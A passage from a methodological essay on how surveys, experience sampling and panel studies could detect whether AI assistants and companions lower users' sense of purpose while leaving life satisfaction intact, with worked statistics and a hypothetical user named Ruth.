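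The rise in meaning that Womick and colleagues report also depends on their holding mood constant. People in a bad mood usually report less meaning, so this adjustment raised the estimate for the group whose mood had worsened. In a study of AI companions, the same adjustment could mislead in the other direction. If the companion improves people's mood, the adjustment will lower the companion group's estimated purpose, and could show a loss even if their scores didn't change. Researchers should report the unadjusted change first.

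Good mood appears to raise reported meaning. King, Hicks and colleagues (2006), in *Positive Affect and the Experience of Meaning in Life*, had 194 students read a story about rescuing a lost child, one about causing a fatal crash, or a neutral one. Those who read the happy story rated their own lives as more meaningful, unless the instructions warned them that the story might have affected their mood. The evidence is modest, since the key test was one-tailed and an earlier experiment had failed to induce good mood. Still, it suggests that Ruth's pleasant evening with her companion could raise her purpose score the next morning, making a real divergence between purpose and satisfaction look smaller than it is. A simple check would be to show the warning to a random half of survey respondents and see whether the difference between AI users and others grows.

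For some people, purpose and satisfaction scores may be unable to diverge. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* cites interviews in which about half of a group of young Malaysians saw leading a happy life as the meaning of life.

### What subtraction does

The obvious way to look for divergence is to put both scores in SD units and subtract purpose from satisfaction. A widening gap would mean that the two had diverged. The trouble is that subtraction removes what the scores have in common, most of which is real, and keeps their random errors. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem with differences between scores on psychological tests. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* (2026) gives the formula, which for two scores with equal variances becomes

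reliability of the gap = (average reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation).

If two scales each have a reliability of .86 and correlate .70, the difference between their scores has a reliability of (.86 − .70) ÷ .30, or about .53. When each score is standardized to a variance of 1, .14 of that variance is error. The difference has a variance of only .60 but contains the error from both scores, so .28 of the .60 is error.

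Divergence is a change in the gap from one round to the next, so the formula applies twice. If people's gaps correlate .40 between rounds, the reliability of the change is (.53 − .40) ÷ .60, or about .22. Better scales help a good deal. Baumeister and colleagues' scales had reliabilities above .94. If two such scales correlated .70, the reliability of a single gap would be .80 or more, though each scale reached its high reliability with three nearly identical questions.

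Ruth's loss is larger than measurement error would usually produce. A change in the gap contains four errors, one for each scale at each round, so its typical error is √(4 × .14), or about 0.75 SD. A change of up to roughly 1.5 SD in one person could therefore be chance. Ruth's presence score fell by 2.4 points, or about 1.8 SD. This method could not identify someone whose purpose had fallen by half an SD.

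The low reliability of difference scores is a much smaller problem for group averages. *Beyond classical metrics* (2026) explains that a difference score can be unreliable simply because everyone changed by a similar amount. If an assistant lowered every user's sense of purpose by exactly 0.3 SD, the difference scores would not distinguish one user from another, but the average would still fall by 0.3 SD.

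### Modelling both outcomes together

A company or researcher interested in averages can skip the subtraction and fit two equations at once:

- purpose now = a₁ + b₁ × AI + c₁ × purpose before + d₁ × satisfaction before + error₁
- satisfaction now = a₂ + b₂ × AI + c₂ × satisfaction before + d₂ × purpose before + error₂

Here "AI" is 1 for people in the AI group and 0 for the comparison group, so b₁ and b₂ estimate how much the groups differ in purpose and satisfaction, respectively. The model also estimates how strongly the two errors correlate. Researchers can then test whether purpose fell (b₁ below zero), whether satisfaction held (b₂ close to zero or above it) and whether purpose fell by more than satisfaction did (b₁ below b₂). With enough items per scale, they can use a structural equation model to run the same tests on the latent scores and correct for random error.

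Suppose a trial has 500 people in each group, and purpose ends up 0.20 SD lower in the AI group while satisfaction ends up 0.05 SD lower. Ignoring the earlier scores for simplicity, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, is −0.32 to −0.08 for purpose and −0.17 to 0.07 for satisfaction. The difference between the two effects is −0.15 SD. The two estimates are correlated, because a sample that happens to include unusually contented people tends to score high on both measures. This correlation makes the gap between purpose and satisfaction a poor score for individuals, but it makes the comparison between groups more precise. With a correlation of .70, the interval for the −0.15 difference is −0.25 to −0.05. Treating the estimates as independent would widen it to −0.33 to 0.03, which includes zero and would make the result inconclusive.

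### Why "no significant change" is not enough

The change in satisfaction in that trial was not significant, but this does not show that satisfaction held. The data are compatible with a fall of 0.17 SD, almost as large as the estimated fall in purpose. A non-significant result means only that the study could not rule out zero change. Small studies can rule out very little, so they most easily make an outcome look stable. With 50 people per group, satisfaction could drop by a third of an SD without the result being significant.

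An equivalence test takes a meaningful difference as its null hypothesis. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be negligible, say 0.10 SD. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of 0.10 SD or more and the other to rule out a rise that large. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. In the example the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.05, so the equivalence test fails. The trial has shown that purpose fell, and that it fell by more than satisfaction did, but not whether satisfaction held.

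The margin should be no wider than 0.10 SD. Research on people who stop using AI reports an effect on loneliness of about that size, so with a wider margin researchers would dismiss changes as large as those they are trying to find. In Goodman and colleagues' sample, the life-satisfaction total ran from 5 to 25 with an SD of 5.47, so 0.10 SD is about half a point. That is equivalent to half the respondents lowering one of their five answers by one step, which most people would call small. A noisy satisfaction measure makes the test too easy to pass, because random error inflates the SD. On a single item with a reliability of .5, a fall of 0.14 SD in true satisfaction would look like a fall of 0.10 SD.

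Divergence as defined here includes cases where satisfaction rises, so a study can test only against a fall, using what is called a non-inferiority test. Testing against a rise as well is worthwhile when the claim is that satisfaction stayed the same.

### How many people

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that is really there, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

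2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference in SD)², or about 15.7 ÷ (difference in SD)².

Detecting a difference of 0.30 SD therefore requires about 175 people per group, and detecting 0.10 SD requires nine times as many. The formula gives about 540 per group for 0.17 SD, which is close to Womick and colleagues' calculation for their first experiment that 1,053 people in two roughly equal groups could detect a difference of that size. An equivalence test uses 1.645 and 1.28 in place of 1.96 and 0.84, assuming the true difference is zero.

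| What the study has to show | People per group | With a baseline score that correlates .7 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose differs by 0.30 SD | 175 | 90 |
| Purpose differs by 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 800 |
| Satisfaction is within 0.10 SD in both directions | 1,710 | 875 |
| Satisfaction has not fallen by 0.10 SD or more | 1,240 | 630 |

The last column shows the value of asking everyone the same questions before the study starts. If baseline scores correlate .7 with final scores, they account for 49% (.7²) of the variation in final scores. That leaves 51% to obscure the difference between the groups, so the study needs only about 51% as many people as it would without the baseline.

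The reduction in sample size depends on how stable the scores are. Over one month, Baumeister and colleagues found correlations of .76 for meaning and .82 for happiness, which would cut the required samples to 42% and 33% of their original size. Over two years, King and colleagues found a correlation of only .46 for a set of meaning items, which would leave 79%. Analysts should include the baseline in the model, as in the two equations above, rather than subtract it from the final score. With a correlation of .46, subtraction gives a score with more variance than the final score alone, so ignoring the baseline would be better than subtracting it.

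These numbers are minimums. If satisfaction fell by a trivial 0.03 SD, an equivalence study without a baseline would need about 2,500 people per group. A study with 80% power for each of two tests also has less than an 80% chance of passing both. Here the chance could be as low as 60%, because a sample that happens to score low makes it easier to show that purpose fell but harder to show that satisfaction held. The numbers also include only people who finish the study. A study that lost nearly two-thirds of its participants in a year, as Zhang and colleagues' survey did, would have to recruit about 4,600 per group to end with 1,710.

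### Losses that people do not report

All of this assumes that a real loss reaches the questionnaire. Ruth might have lost something and still give the same answers as before.

People get used to things, so Ruth may have felt the emptiness of her reports keenly in the first two months and hardly at all by the second year, although the work had not improved. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* lists adaptation among the reasons why people's feelings can differ from what they have attained, along with "adaptive preferences", where people come to want only what they can realistically get. In the data, adaptation would appear as a dip followed by a recovery. A study that surveyed people only at the start and after two years would miss the dip, but extra rounds in the first months would catch it. Factual questions can then help show whether Ruth has regained what she lost,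 because habituation affects them less. She can be asked to name something she is working towards, or the last repair whose priority she decided herself. It would be good news if both her scores and her answers recovered, but if her scores recover and she still leaves these questions blank, she has probably adapted to the loss and not reversed it.

A change in a person's standards, which psychologists call response shift, is harder to see. Suppose Ruth rated her sense of purpose 5 out of 7 two years ago and gives the same rating today, but now counts getting through her inbox as having a purpose. A common check, the "then-test", asks her at the second round to rate her earlier self again by her present standards. If she gives that earlier self a 7, her sense of purpose has fallen two points by those standards, even though her original ratings didn't change. But the test relies on memory,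 and people may idealise the past or assume that they must have changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking everyone at each round to rate the same fictional person, using a short description like those Martela and Steger wrote. If Ruth gives the same description a 4 in the first round and a 6 in the second, her standards have dropped. Statistical tests of whether the items still relate to one another in the same way can also reveal some shifts, but not one that raises every answer equally, because that leaves those relations unchanged.

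Some people rate everything high, which inflates the correlation between purpose and satisfaction scales and makes the two look more alike than they are. In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, a tendency to give socially desirable answers correlated .49 with mood, .42 with life satisfaction and .48 with eudaimonia. This distorts one-off surveys most, because people who rate everything high may also be the keenest users of AI. Anthropic's survey of Claude users applies a correction for it. Measuring change in the same people removes the effect of a stable response style, because the style raises their scores equally in both rounds. Subtracting one scale from the other also removes it if the style raises both scales by the same amount. Neither method solves the problem of people who start at the top of the scale. Someone who answers 7 to every purpose item could lose a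 good deal of purpose before any answer drops to 6, so researchers should report how many people start at the maximum. The reverse-worded item about lacking a clear purpose can also help identify careless answers, because anyone who strongly agrees with both it and its opposite is probably not reading closely.

The last problem is more particular to AI. When Ruth reads "I feel capable at what I do", she may count the assistant's ability as her own, so her competence score could hold steady while her unaided performance declined. A survey can ask about her work both with and without the tools she normally uses, but she may not know how capable she is without them until she tries. A short unaided task is a better test. She could rank ten boilers by how likely they are to fail, say how many of the worst three she expects to have identified, and check her answers after the winter. Only a random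 sample of users needs to do this, but the comparison group must do the same task, because people who have never used an assistant can also be overconfident.

Few accountants mind being slow at long division, so researchers should follow up by asking Ruth whether she still thinks of judging boilers as her own skill and whether she would want it back if she lost it.

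## Asking people several times a day

People filling in a purpose scale have to sum up months of their lives in one sitting. In experience sampling, they instead answer a few short questions about the present, several times a day on ordinary days. Researchers can use the answers to see whether the hours people spend with an AI feel pleasant and whether those same hours feel worthwhile.

### Two weeks of prompts

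Suppose Ruth joins a two-week study that prompts her by phone five times a day between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. The researchers split these twelve hours into five blocks and pick a random minute in each. She can't plan around the prompts, but they still cover both her working day and her evening with the companion. Fixed times are simpler to run, and the young adults in *Daily variability in mood and subjective cognitive function* answered at noon, 5 p.m. and 9 p.m. for two weeks. But with fixed times, Ruth might be at lunch for every noon prompt.

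At each prompt, the participant rates how pleasant and how worthwhile her current activity is, both from 0 to 6. Both ratings cover the same moment. The app should vary which question comes first, since the first answer may affect the second. She then reports whether she has used an AI since the last prompt and, if so, what for and who made the decisions.

Researchers can check participants' accounts of their AI use against logs from their phones. Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, wrote an Android app that logged every app that 45 American adults opened over two weeks. It recorded 86,402 uses and asked participants about 9,318 of them, with prompts at least half an hour apart. Participants received about 13 prompts a day and answered 86% of them, typically in 11 seconds. Three people complained that they had received prompts while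 driving.

A log records that someone opened an app but often not why. Lukoff and colleagues' participants used the Chrome browser to look up information half the time, and otherwise for entertainment, social media, messages or getting things done. A chatbot is at least as versatile, so an hour in Ruth's log could be work or companionship. If her assistant is built into her word processor, a phone log wouldn't record it. Some phones also block tracking software, so the adolescents in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, a 100-day study of social media, looked up their own screen-time figures each day. An AI company could supply the start and end times of each session without revealing what anyone said.

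Answering questions several times a day takes effort, so researchers usually pay participants. Lukoff and colleagues gave each participant a $75 gift card. At that rate, paying 200 people would cost $15,000. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, paid $1 for each daily chatbot session and a $15 bonus for completing all seven.

### Reconstructing yesterday

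The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others introduced a less demanding method, day reconstruction, in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and rate how they felt in each. This takes one sitting and shows how long each episode lasted. The reports of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling.

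The two methods match on general patterns but agree less well on individual ratings. Pollock describes a comparison of them among 200 women in full-time work, in informal notes on a 2009-era workshop. The women's momentary and reconstructed ratings of happiness, tiredness, stress and anger correlated between .2 and .7. Day reconstruction is therefore better suited to comparing kinds of activity than to finding out how one person felt at a particular moment.

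Daily diaries are even less work for participants, who usually fill in one short questionnaire each evening. A trial in which people gave up ChatGPT also used daily surveys. Diaries suit questions about the day as a whole, such as whether a participant did anything towards a goal of their own, but they can't easily separate time spent with the AI from the rest of the day.

### Where pleasure and worth came apart

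*Accounting for the richness of daily activities* (White and Dolan, 2009) extended day reconstruction to measure thoughts as well as feelings. *Maybe having kids is a good idea after all* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that 625 people rated about ten episodes each for pleasure and for "reward", which included whether the activity was worthwhile or meaningful. Of 18 activities, work scored highest on reward but low on pleasure. Time with children scored almost as high as work on reward, but only in the middle on pleasure, far below watching television. Commuting scored low on both.

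According to Pollock's notes on a talk by White, pleasure and reward also had a slight negative correlation across activities. Pollock plausibly explains that people mostly drop activities that give them neither, so the unpleasant ones that remain tend to be rewarding. (Commuting is an exception, presumably because few people can drop it.) The correlation turned slightly positive once White and Dolan weighted activities by their duration, so the negative correlation is weak evidence that more pleasant activities are generally less rewarding. It does suggest a risk with AI assistants, because people will hand over the unpleasant parts of their work first, and some of those may be the parts they found most worthwhile.

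The American Time Use Survey, a large official survey, has asked a national sample both questions. Interviewers take people through the previous day by telephone, then pick three activities at random. According to Pew Research Center's *Parents’ Time with Kids More Rewarding Than Paid Work* (2013), they ask how happy, tired, stressed, sad and in pain the person felt during each one, and finally "how meaningful did you consider what you were doing?" Answers run from 0 to 6.

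Dolan, Kudrna and Stone (2016), in *The Measure Matters*, analysed ratings of 64,636 activities by 21,736 people. Happiness and meaning shared only 16% of their variation, a correlation of .4. In Goodman and colleagues' survey, meaning in life and life satisfaction correlated .69, so meaning and happiness seem easier to tell apart when people rate single activities than when they rate their whole lives. Some of the difference is noise, because each activity rating was a single answer. If both questions had a reliability of .6, the true correlation would be about .67.

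Pew Research Center found that parents felt "very happy" in 41% of their leisure activities and 35% of their child care, yet they rated child care as more meaningful on average, according to the Institute for Family Studies. Parents called paid work "very meaningful" 36% of the time, against 62% for child care, HuffPost reported. Paid work fared better in White and Dolan's study, but the two studies used different samples and questions, and a job can easily seem worthwhile without seeming very meaningful.

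The Time Use Survey is of little use for studying AI. It asked these questions in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2021, all before ChatGPT appeared, according to *A comparison of transient experiential wellbeing across health enhancing behaviours* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2026). It also records only a person's main activity, so Ruth's use of the assistant would be recorded only as "work". Until March 2013, a programming error usually excluded the last eligible activity of the day, which was often television. Statisticians can correct for this with weights, but a similar error in a study of AI companions would lose many of the evening conversations the study was meant to capture.

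Lukoff and colleagues' study is the closest model for studying AI. When participants closed an app, the researchers sometimes prompted them to answer, "How much do you feel like you have spent your time on something meaningful?" On a seven-point scale, participants rated browsing social media 0.67 points lower than getting things done, and entertainment 0.56 points lower. They rated using the phone out of habit, to pass the time, 0.68 points lower than using it for a specific goal, whatever the type of use. These gaps are about half a standard deviation or slightly less. The analysis covered only meaning, so it doesn't show whether pleasure fell too. But it suggests that a study of AI should record why people opened the chatbot as well as what they did with it.

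The researchers also report that purpose faded during use. People reported a specific goal in 65.6% of prompts at the start of a session, 51.4% in the middle and 55.7% at the end. However, each session received only one prompt, and the middle and end prompts required a session of at least 15 seconds. If very short sessions, such as checking an address, more often have a purpose, some of the decline comes from comparing different sessions. Comparing the start of AI conversations with the end of long ones would have the same problem.

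### Comparing Ruth with herself

In a one-off survey, people who use AI a lot may differ from others in countless ways. Repeated answers allow a different comparison, between Ruth when she has used AI more than she usually does and Ruth when she has used it less. The model is

momentary score = personal average + effect of using AI more than usual for oneself + carry-over from the previous score + error,

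or in symbols

yᵢₜ = μᵢ + β(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + φ(yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − μᵢ) + eᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is person i's rating at prompt t, and μᵢ is that person's average rating. The time spent with AI since the last prompt is xᵢₜ, and the person's usual amount is x̄ᵢ. The coefficient β is the change in rating that goes with an extra hour with AI, and φ is the share of a rise or dip in the rating that remains at the next prompt.

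Suppose Ruth's average rating for "worthwhile" is 4.0, β is −0.3 and φ is 0.2. At four o'clock she has used the assistant for an hour more than usual, and her previous rating was 3, one point below her average. Her predicted rating is 4.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 3.5. Researchers would fit a second equation for "pleasant". Momentary divergence would mean a negative β for "worthwhile" and a near-zero or positive β for "pleasant".

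Anything about Ruth that stays the same for two weeks is already in her personal average. Her temperament and job can't produce a false effect, because they are the same whether she uses AI a lot or a little. *From surviving to thriving* illustrates the same distinction with sleep. Whether John, who sleeps better than Jane, is happier than she is is a separate question from whether he is happier on the days after he sleeps well.

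Researchers still can't conclude from the model that AI use caused the change, because a person's circumstances vary too. Ruth may talk to her companion because an afternoon has felt pointless. Lukoff and colleagues' participants described reaching for their phones when they were bored, tired or upset. The previous score accounts for some of this, but an argument between two prompts could both lower her rating and lead her to talk to the companion. Deadlines and weekends could also affect both AI use and ratings. Researchers can adjust for the time and day, but they would need to assign AI use at random to rule out the rest.

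The number of usable answers also shrinks quickly. With 200 people, 14 days, 5 prompts a day and 75% compliance, a study collects

200 × 14 × 5 × 0.75 = 10,500 answers.

If 15% of the answers follow some use of AI, that gives 1,575 answers, or about eight per person. Fewer can be used to estimate the carry-over term, because it needs two answered prompts in a row on the same day. Five prompts a day make four pairs of consecutive prompts, and people answer both prompts in about 56% of these pairs (0.75²). That leaves 6,300 answers, of which 945 follow AI use.

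This is enough data to estimate the average effect. If people use AI about equally often, and its effect varies between them with an SD of 0.3, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of roughly 0.12 SD between moments with and without AI, where the SD is the spread of one person's ratings. There is far too little data to judge how AI affects Ruth in particular. Even if researchers drop the carry-over term and use all her answers, the estimate of her own difference would have a margin of error of about three-quarters of an SD. Real use is also uneven, and if 30 heavy users supply half of the AI moments, the result will mostly describe them.

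### What studies of AI users have asked

De Freitas and colleagues ran the best-known week-long study, the fourth in their paper, in April 2024. They randomly assigned people either to chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day or only to answer questions. The chatbot group rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after each session. Averaged over the week, their ratings fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, a small effect of 0.20 SD. The drop was significant on each of the seven days.

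People who answer the same questions twice in twenty minutes may guess what the researchers hope to see. To rule this out, De Freitas and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they asked about loneliness only after the chat. Loneliness averaged 25.6 with the companion and 36.9 with a chatbot that could do little more than arithmetic and grammar, so the drop in loneliness does not depend on asking twice.

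The study gives little reason to think that the companion produced any lasting improvement, because loneliness also fell by about 1.4 points a day in the control group, which had no chatbot. The working paper's abstract had said that the companion reduces loneliness "over the course of a week". The abstract of the published version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* refers more cautiously to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) adds that the benefits did not accumulate from one session to the next.

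*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 adults in Australia who already used role-play companions. For seven days, participants chatted with characters on the researchers' own platform and rated their mood with emojis when they logged in, after five minutes and after ten. They then stopped for a week. They also completed a depression questionnaire on days 0, 7 and 14. Mood tended to rise within each day's session, although the rise was not significant among the 12 people whose main problem was social anxiety. That group's mood declined over the week of use.

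The most worrying result concerns ten people with mild distress, whose depression scores fell during the week of chatting and rose again after it. Deng and colleagues call the rise significant and report a p-value of .040, but their test statistic of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about .29. The size of the trend they report also fits .29, so the rise could easily be chance. The earlier fall is hard to interpret too, because there was no comparison group and people with high scores tend to score closer to average the next time whatever they do.

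The study also collected mood ratings only at login or during a chat, so the researchers can't compare hours with the companion to hours without it. They report 2,142 ratings, which is exactly three a day for seven days from each of 102 people. Either nobody missed a rating, or the 102 are only the people who finished.

Other recent studies also focused on mood. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared chatbot conversations with journaling and found that the conversations improved momentary happiness. In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction and its impact on loneliness*, people who kept diaries about ChatGPT mentioned a temporary lift in mood and more motivation to act, but they kept the diaries irregularly. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a four-week diary study of two chatbots, measured well-being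 every two weeks with a scale that covers mood, vitality and interest. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 students in which a daily chatbot conversation did no better than a one-sentence journal entry.

None of these studies asked how meaningful or worthwhile the time felt. There also appears to be no experience-sampling study of AI assistants at work, where Ruth's loss began. The existing evidence supports the claim of short-term relief, especially from loneliness, but does not test the momentary form of divergence. De Freitas and colleagues could have tested it by adding one question to their design.

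### Fatigue and self-consciousness

Frequent questions tire people, and those who stop answering may differ from the rest. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out within a week, compared with 14% of the control group. The chatbot session took about 20 minutes a day, while the control group's daily survey took 1.4. If people who found the chats pointless were more likely to leave, the results would overstate how satisfied the chatbot group was. The researchers got similar results when they included the dropouts, which is somewhat reassuring.

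Individual missed prompts can also bias the results. Ruth is most likely to ignore her phone when something absorbs her, and those may be her most worthwhile moments. Usage logs help because they keep recording when she doesn't answer. If the logs show that people miss prompts more often during AI sessions than at other times, researchers know that the answers under-represent those sessions.

The questions can also change what they measure, a problem known as reactivity. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that their control group may have grown less lonely because a daily check-in felt caring. A participant in Lukoff and colleagues' study wanted to use his phone less after realising "how glued I was". Someone asked five times a day whether her work is worthwhile might start to doubt that it is, or might look for something more worthwhile to do. To estimate this effect, researchers can randomly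 assign half of the participants to receive no prompts and have everyone fill in the full questionnaire at the start and the end.

### A worthwhile hour and a worthwhile life

The larger problem is that Ruth could find her hours worthwhile for two weeks and still lack a sense of purpose. Purpose concerns whether those hours serve a larger aim, and a prompt about the last ten minutes doesn't measure that.

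The Time Use Survey gives some idea of how loose the connection is. Dolan and colleagues found that the meaning of people's activities shared only 3% of its variation with how they rated their lives on a ladder from worst possible to best possible, while happiness shared 9%. Unemployed people placed their lives lower on the ladder than people with jobs did but rated their daily experiences about the same, even though losing a job is a larger and more sudden change than anything that has happened to Ruth. However, the ladder measures satisfaction more than purpose, and Dolan and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied how meaning in daily activities relates to meaning as a lasting trait.

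Researchers also can't assume that more hours spent on worthwhile activities mean a greater overall sense of purpose. Henwood, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) found in *The duration of daily activities has no impact* that people who spent longer in happier activities did not report being happier overall. The same may be true of worthwhile activities and purpose.

A slow loss is also too small to see between two prompts. Suppose Ruth's average rating for "worthwhile" fell by 1.5 points over two years. In any two weeks it would fall by about 0.03. If her ratings vary about as much as those in Lukoff and colleagues' study, with an SD of 1.4, the average of her 52 answers has a margin of error of nearly 0.4. The within-person model makes the loss even harder to detect because it compares her AI use with her own recent habits. If the assistant has steadily lowered her ratings, that loss is already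 part of her personal average, which the model removes. And if she uses the assistant for the same amount of time every day, the model has no variation in use to relate to her ratings.

Researchers can address this by repeating the two weeks of prompts later. The difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 0.55 points, or somewhat more because answers given close together tend to be similar. A fall of 1.5 points over two years would be clear. Each round should include the full purpose scale, because if Ruth's score on it fell while her hourly ratings held steady, that would mean her individual days still felt worthwhile.

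## Following the same users for months

Ruth lost her sense of purpose over two years, so a study could have detected the loss only by questioning her more than once in that time. A panel study does this by asking the same people the same questions again after weeks, months or years. Researchers call many studies of AI companions "longitudinal", but readers can infer little from the label. Pi and Hunter (2026), in *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions*, reviewed 17 such studies and found that none defined the term. Few tracked changes in people's behaviour or well-being beyond comparing a single "before" with a single "after". *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that years of experience on a platform don't make a comparison longitudinal, so surveying long-standing users once isn't enough.

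### When to ask, and whom to compare

The first survey should come before people start using the product, or very soon after. Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and about half had used it for over a year. If the app had lowered someone's well-being in the first few weeks, the first survey would have recorded the lower level as that person's starting point. The same would happen if Ruth joined a panel today.

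A reasonable schedule would survey new users at sign-up and again after 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The one-month survey can catch an early dip in sense of purpose that fades as people adjust. Equal gaps from the third month on make the analysis simpler, because AI use may have a different effect over three months than over six. But some people will drop out at each round. If 90% of those remaining answer each follow-up, only 59% of the original group will have answered all six surveys (0.9⁵).

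A panel also needs a comparison group, because people's sense of purpose can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession or a long winter. Suppose the average presence-of-meaning score falls from 5.0 to 4.7 among heavy users and from 5.1 to 5.0 among light users. The heavy users' scores fell by 0.3 points, but the difference between the two changes is only

(4.7 − 5.0) − (5.0 − 5.1) = −0.2 points.

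Light users usually make a fairer comparison than non-users, who may differ from heavy users in age, occupation and outlook. But light users would also experience a little of any effect AI has, which would make the difference between them and heavy users look smaller. It is best to include both light users and non-users. If AI use does lower purpose, light users' scores should fall by more than non-users' and by less than heavy users'. People will move between the groups, so each round has to ask about use again.

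*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) had a comparison group of this kind. The researchers followed 149 participants for five weeks, and 60 of them kept up their usual AI use. Five weeks is long enough to see changes in how people regard a chatbot, but probably too short to see a change in their sense of purpose.

Researchers must word the questions the same way in every round, but the product may change between rounds. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's internal records, so they couldn't tell whether the company had changed its models or moderation between their two rounds. A company that runs its own panel can record which version each participant used.

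### What two rounds cannot separate

With two rounds of answers, researchers often use a cross-lagged panel model, which uses purpose and AI use in the first round to predict each of them in the second. The model adjusts for first-round scores, but *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, a study of loneliness and conspiracy beliefs, explains that it still treats everyone as fluctuating around one shared average. In reality, some people nearly always have a stronger sense of purpose than others.

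An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI use has no effect on anyone's purpose, but people who generally lack purpose tend to use AI more, so people's usual levels of purpose and AI use correlate at −.40. Suppose also that lasting differences between people account for two-thirds of the variation in each score, and the rest is temporary and random. That share is realistic for some psychological measures. *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour* found shares between 64.5% and 70.9% for the four traits it measured in adolescents.

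Purpose scores in the two rounds would then correlate .67. AI use in the first round would correlate −.40 × .67, or −.27, with purpose in either round. The standardized coefficient for AI use would be

(−.27 − .67 × −.27) ÷ (1 − .27²) ≈ −.10.

Suppose heavy AI users usually have a lower sense of purpose than light users, but AI use doesn't affect it. Researchers would still report that heavier use predicts lower purpose later, because one score is an imperfect guide to a person's usual level. If a heavy user and a light user both score 5 in the first round, the heavy user was probably having an unusually good month and will tend to score lower later.

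The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model deals with this by giving each person an average of their own:

- purposeᵢₜ = group average at round t + Pᵢ + pᵢₜ
- AI useᵢₜ = group average at round t + Aᵢ + aᵢₜ

Pᵢ is how far person i's usual sense of purpose lies above or below the group's, and pᵢₜ is a temporary departure from it at round t. Aᵢ and aᵢₜ are the same for AI use. The model then relates only the temporary departures across rounds:

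- pᵢₜ = αpᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + βaᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error
- aᵢₜ = γaᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + δpᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

If β is below zero, people tend to report less purpose than usual after a period of using AI more than usual. If δ is below zero, a drop in purpose tends to come before a rise in use. Both coefficients can be below zero at once.

This model needs at least three rounds, as *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* points out. Two measures taken twice give four scores per person, and so ten variances and covariances, which are too few to estimate the model's 13 unknowns. A third round gives 21 variances and covariances for 20 unknowns, which is just enough. But *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* reports warnings that the estimates can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four rounds, so a new study should plan for four or five.

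Separating differences between people from changes within each person can even reverse a conclusion. People who spend a lot of time with AI companions might be lonelier than others all year, yet each of them might feel less lonely in the months after using the companion more. Someone advising Ruth would want to know about that change, but a two-round study could easily report only that heavy users are lonelier.

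The random intercepts, like the personal averages in experience sampling, remove the constant influence of stable traits. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* points out that this includes traits nobody measured. Surveys still have to ask about events such as a divorce or a new manager.

The model also shares a weakness with the one for momentary ratings, which is that it can miss a slow, steady decline. A growth model is better suited to detecting one. It fits a line to each person's scores,

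purposeᵢₜ = startᵢ + slopeᵢ × months + error,

and tests whether the lines slope down more steeply for people who use AI more. An extra loss of 0.01 SD a month would be invisible between two rounds but would add up to 0.12 SD in a year. A steeper slope could still have another cause, such as a job that was becoming duller anyway. But a panel designed to detect erosion should include this test as well as the cross-lagged one.

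Lasting differences between users have already complicated studies of chatbots. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-round study, the traditional model fitted poorly until the researchers added direct paths from the first round to the third for measures such as loneliness and social anxiety. This suggests that students differed in lasting ways that one round's scores did not fully capture.

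### From a single survey to a year

The research on Character.AI began with *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a single survey of 1,131 American adults. Companionship was the main reason for using the app for 11.8% of them, and their well-being averaged 0.48 points lower than that of others who used the app as intensively. These appear to be points on a scale from 1 to 7, which would make the gap about a third of a standard deviation.

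*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* also measured companionship in two other ways. When asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few words, 51.0% of participants used terms such as "friend" or "partner", and these people's well-being was 0.32 points lower. In addition, 237 participants donated their chat histories, which contained 4,664 conversations. Those with a larger share of companionship conversations also reported lower well-being. The agreement between these measures matters because many people who treat a chatbot as a companion evidently don't consider companionship their main use.

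Heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being in the full sample (a coefficient of 0.27). This may partly reflect how people answer surveys. The measure of heavy use included being proud of using chatbots and feeling out of touch without them, and someone who tends to agree with survey statements would score high on most of those items and most of the well-being items. The association did not appear among the people who donated their chats.

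A single survey also can't establish whether unhappiness or using AI for companionship came first. Users with fewer close friends were more likely to name companionship as their main use, and unhappy people may turn to AI for company.

Zhang and colleagues tried to establish the order of events by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and then, about a year later, 439 of the same people. They tested whether chatbot use in the first survey predicted well-being in the second, controlling for well-being in the first. They then split the association into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through continued use.

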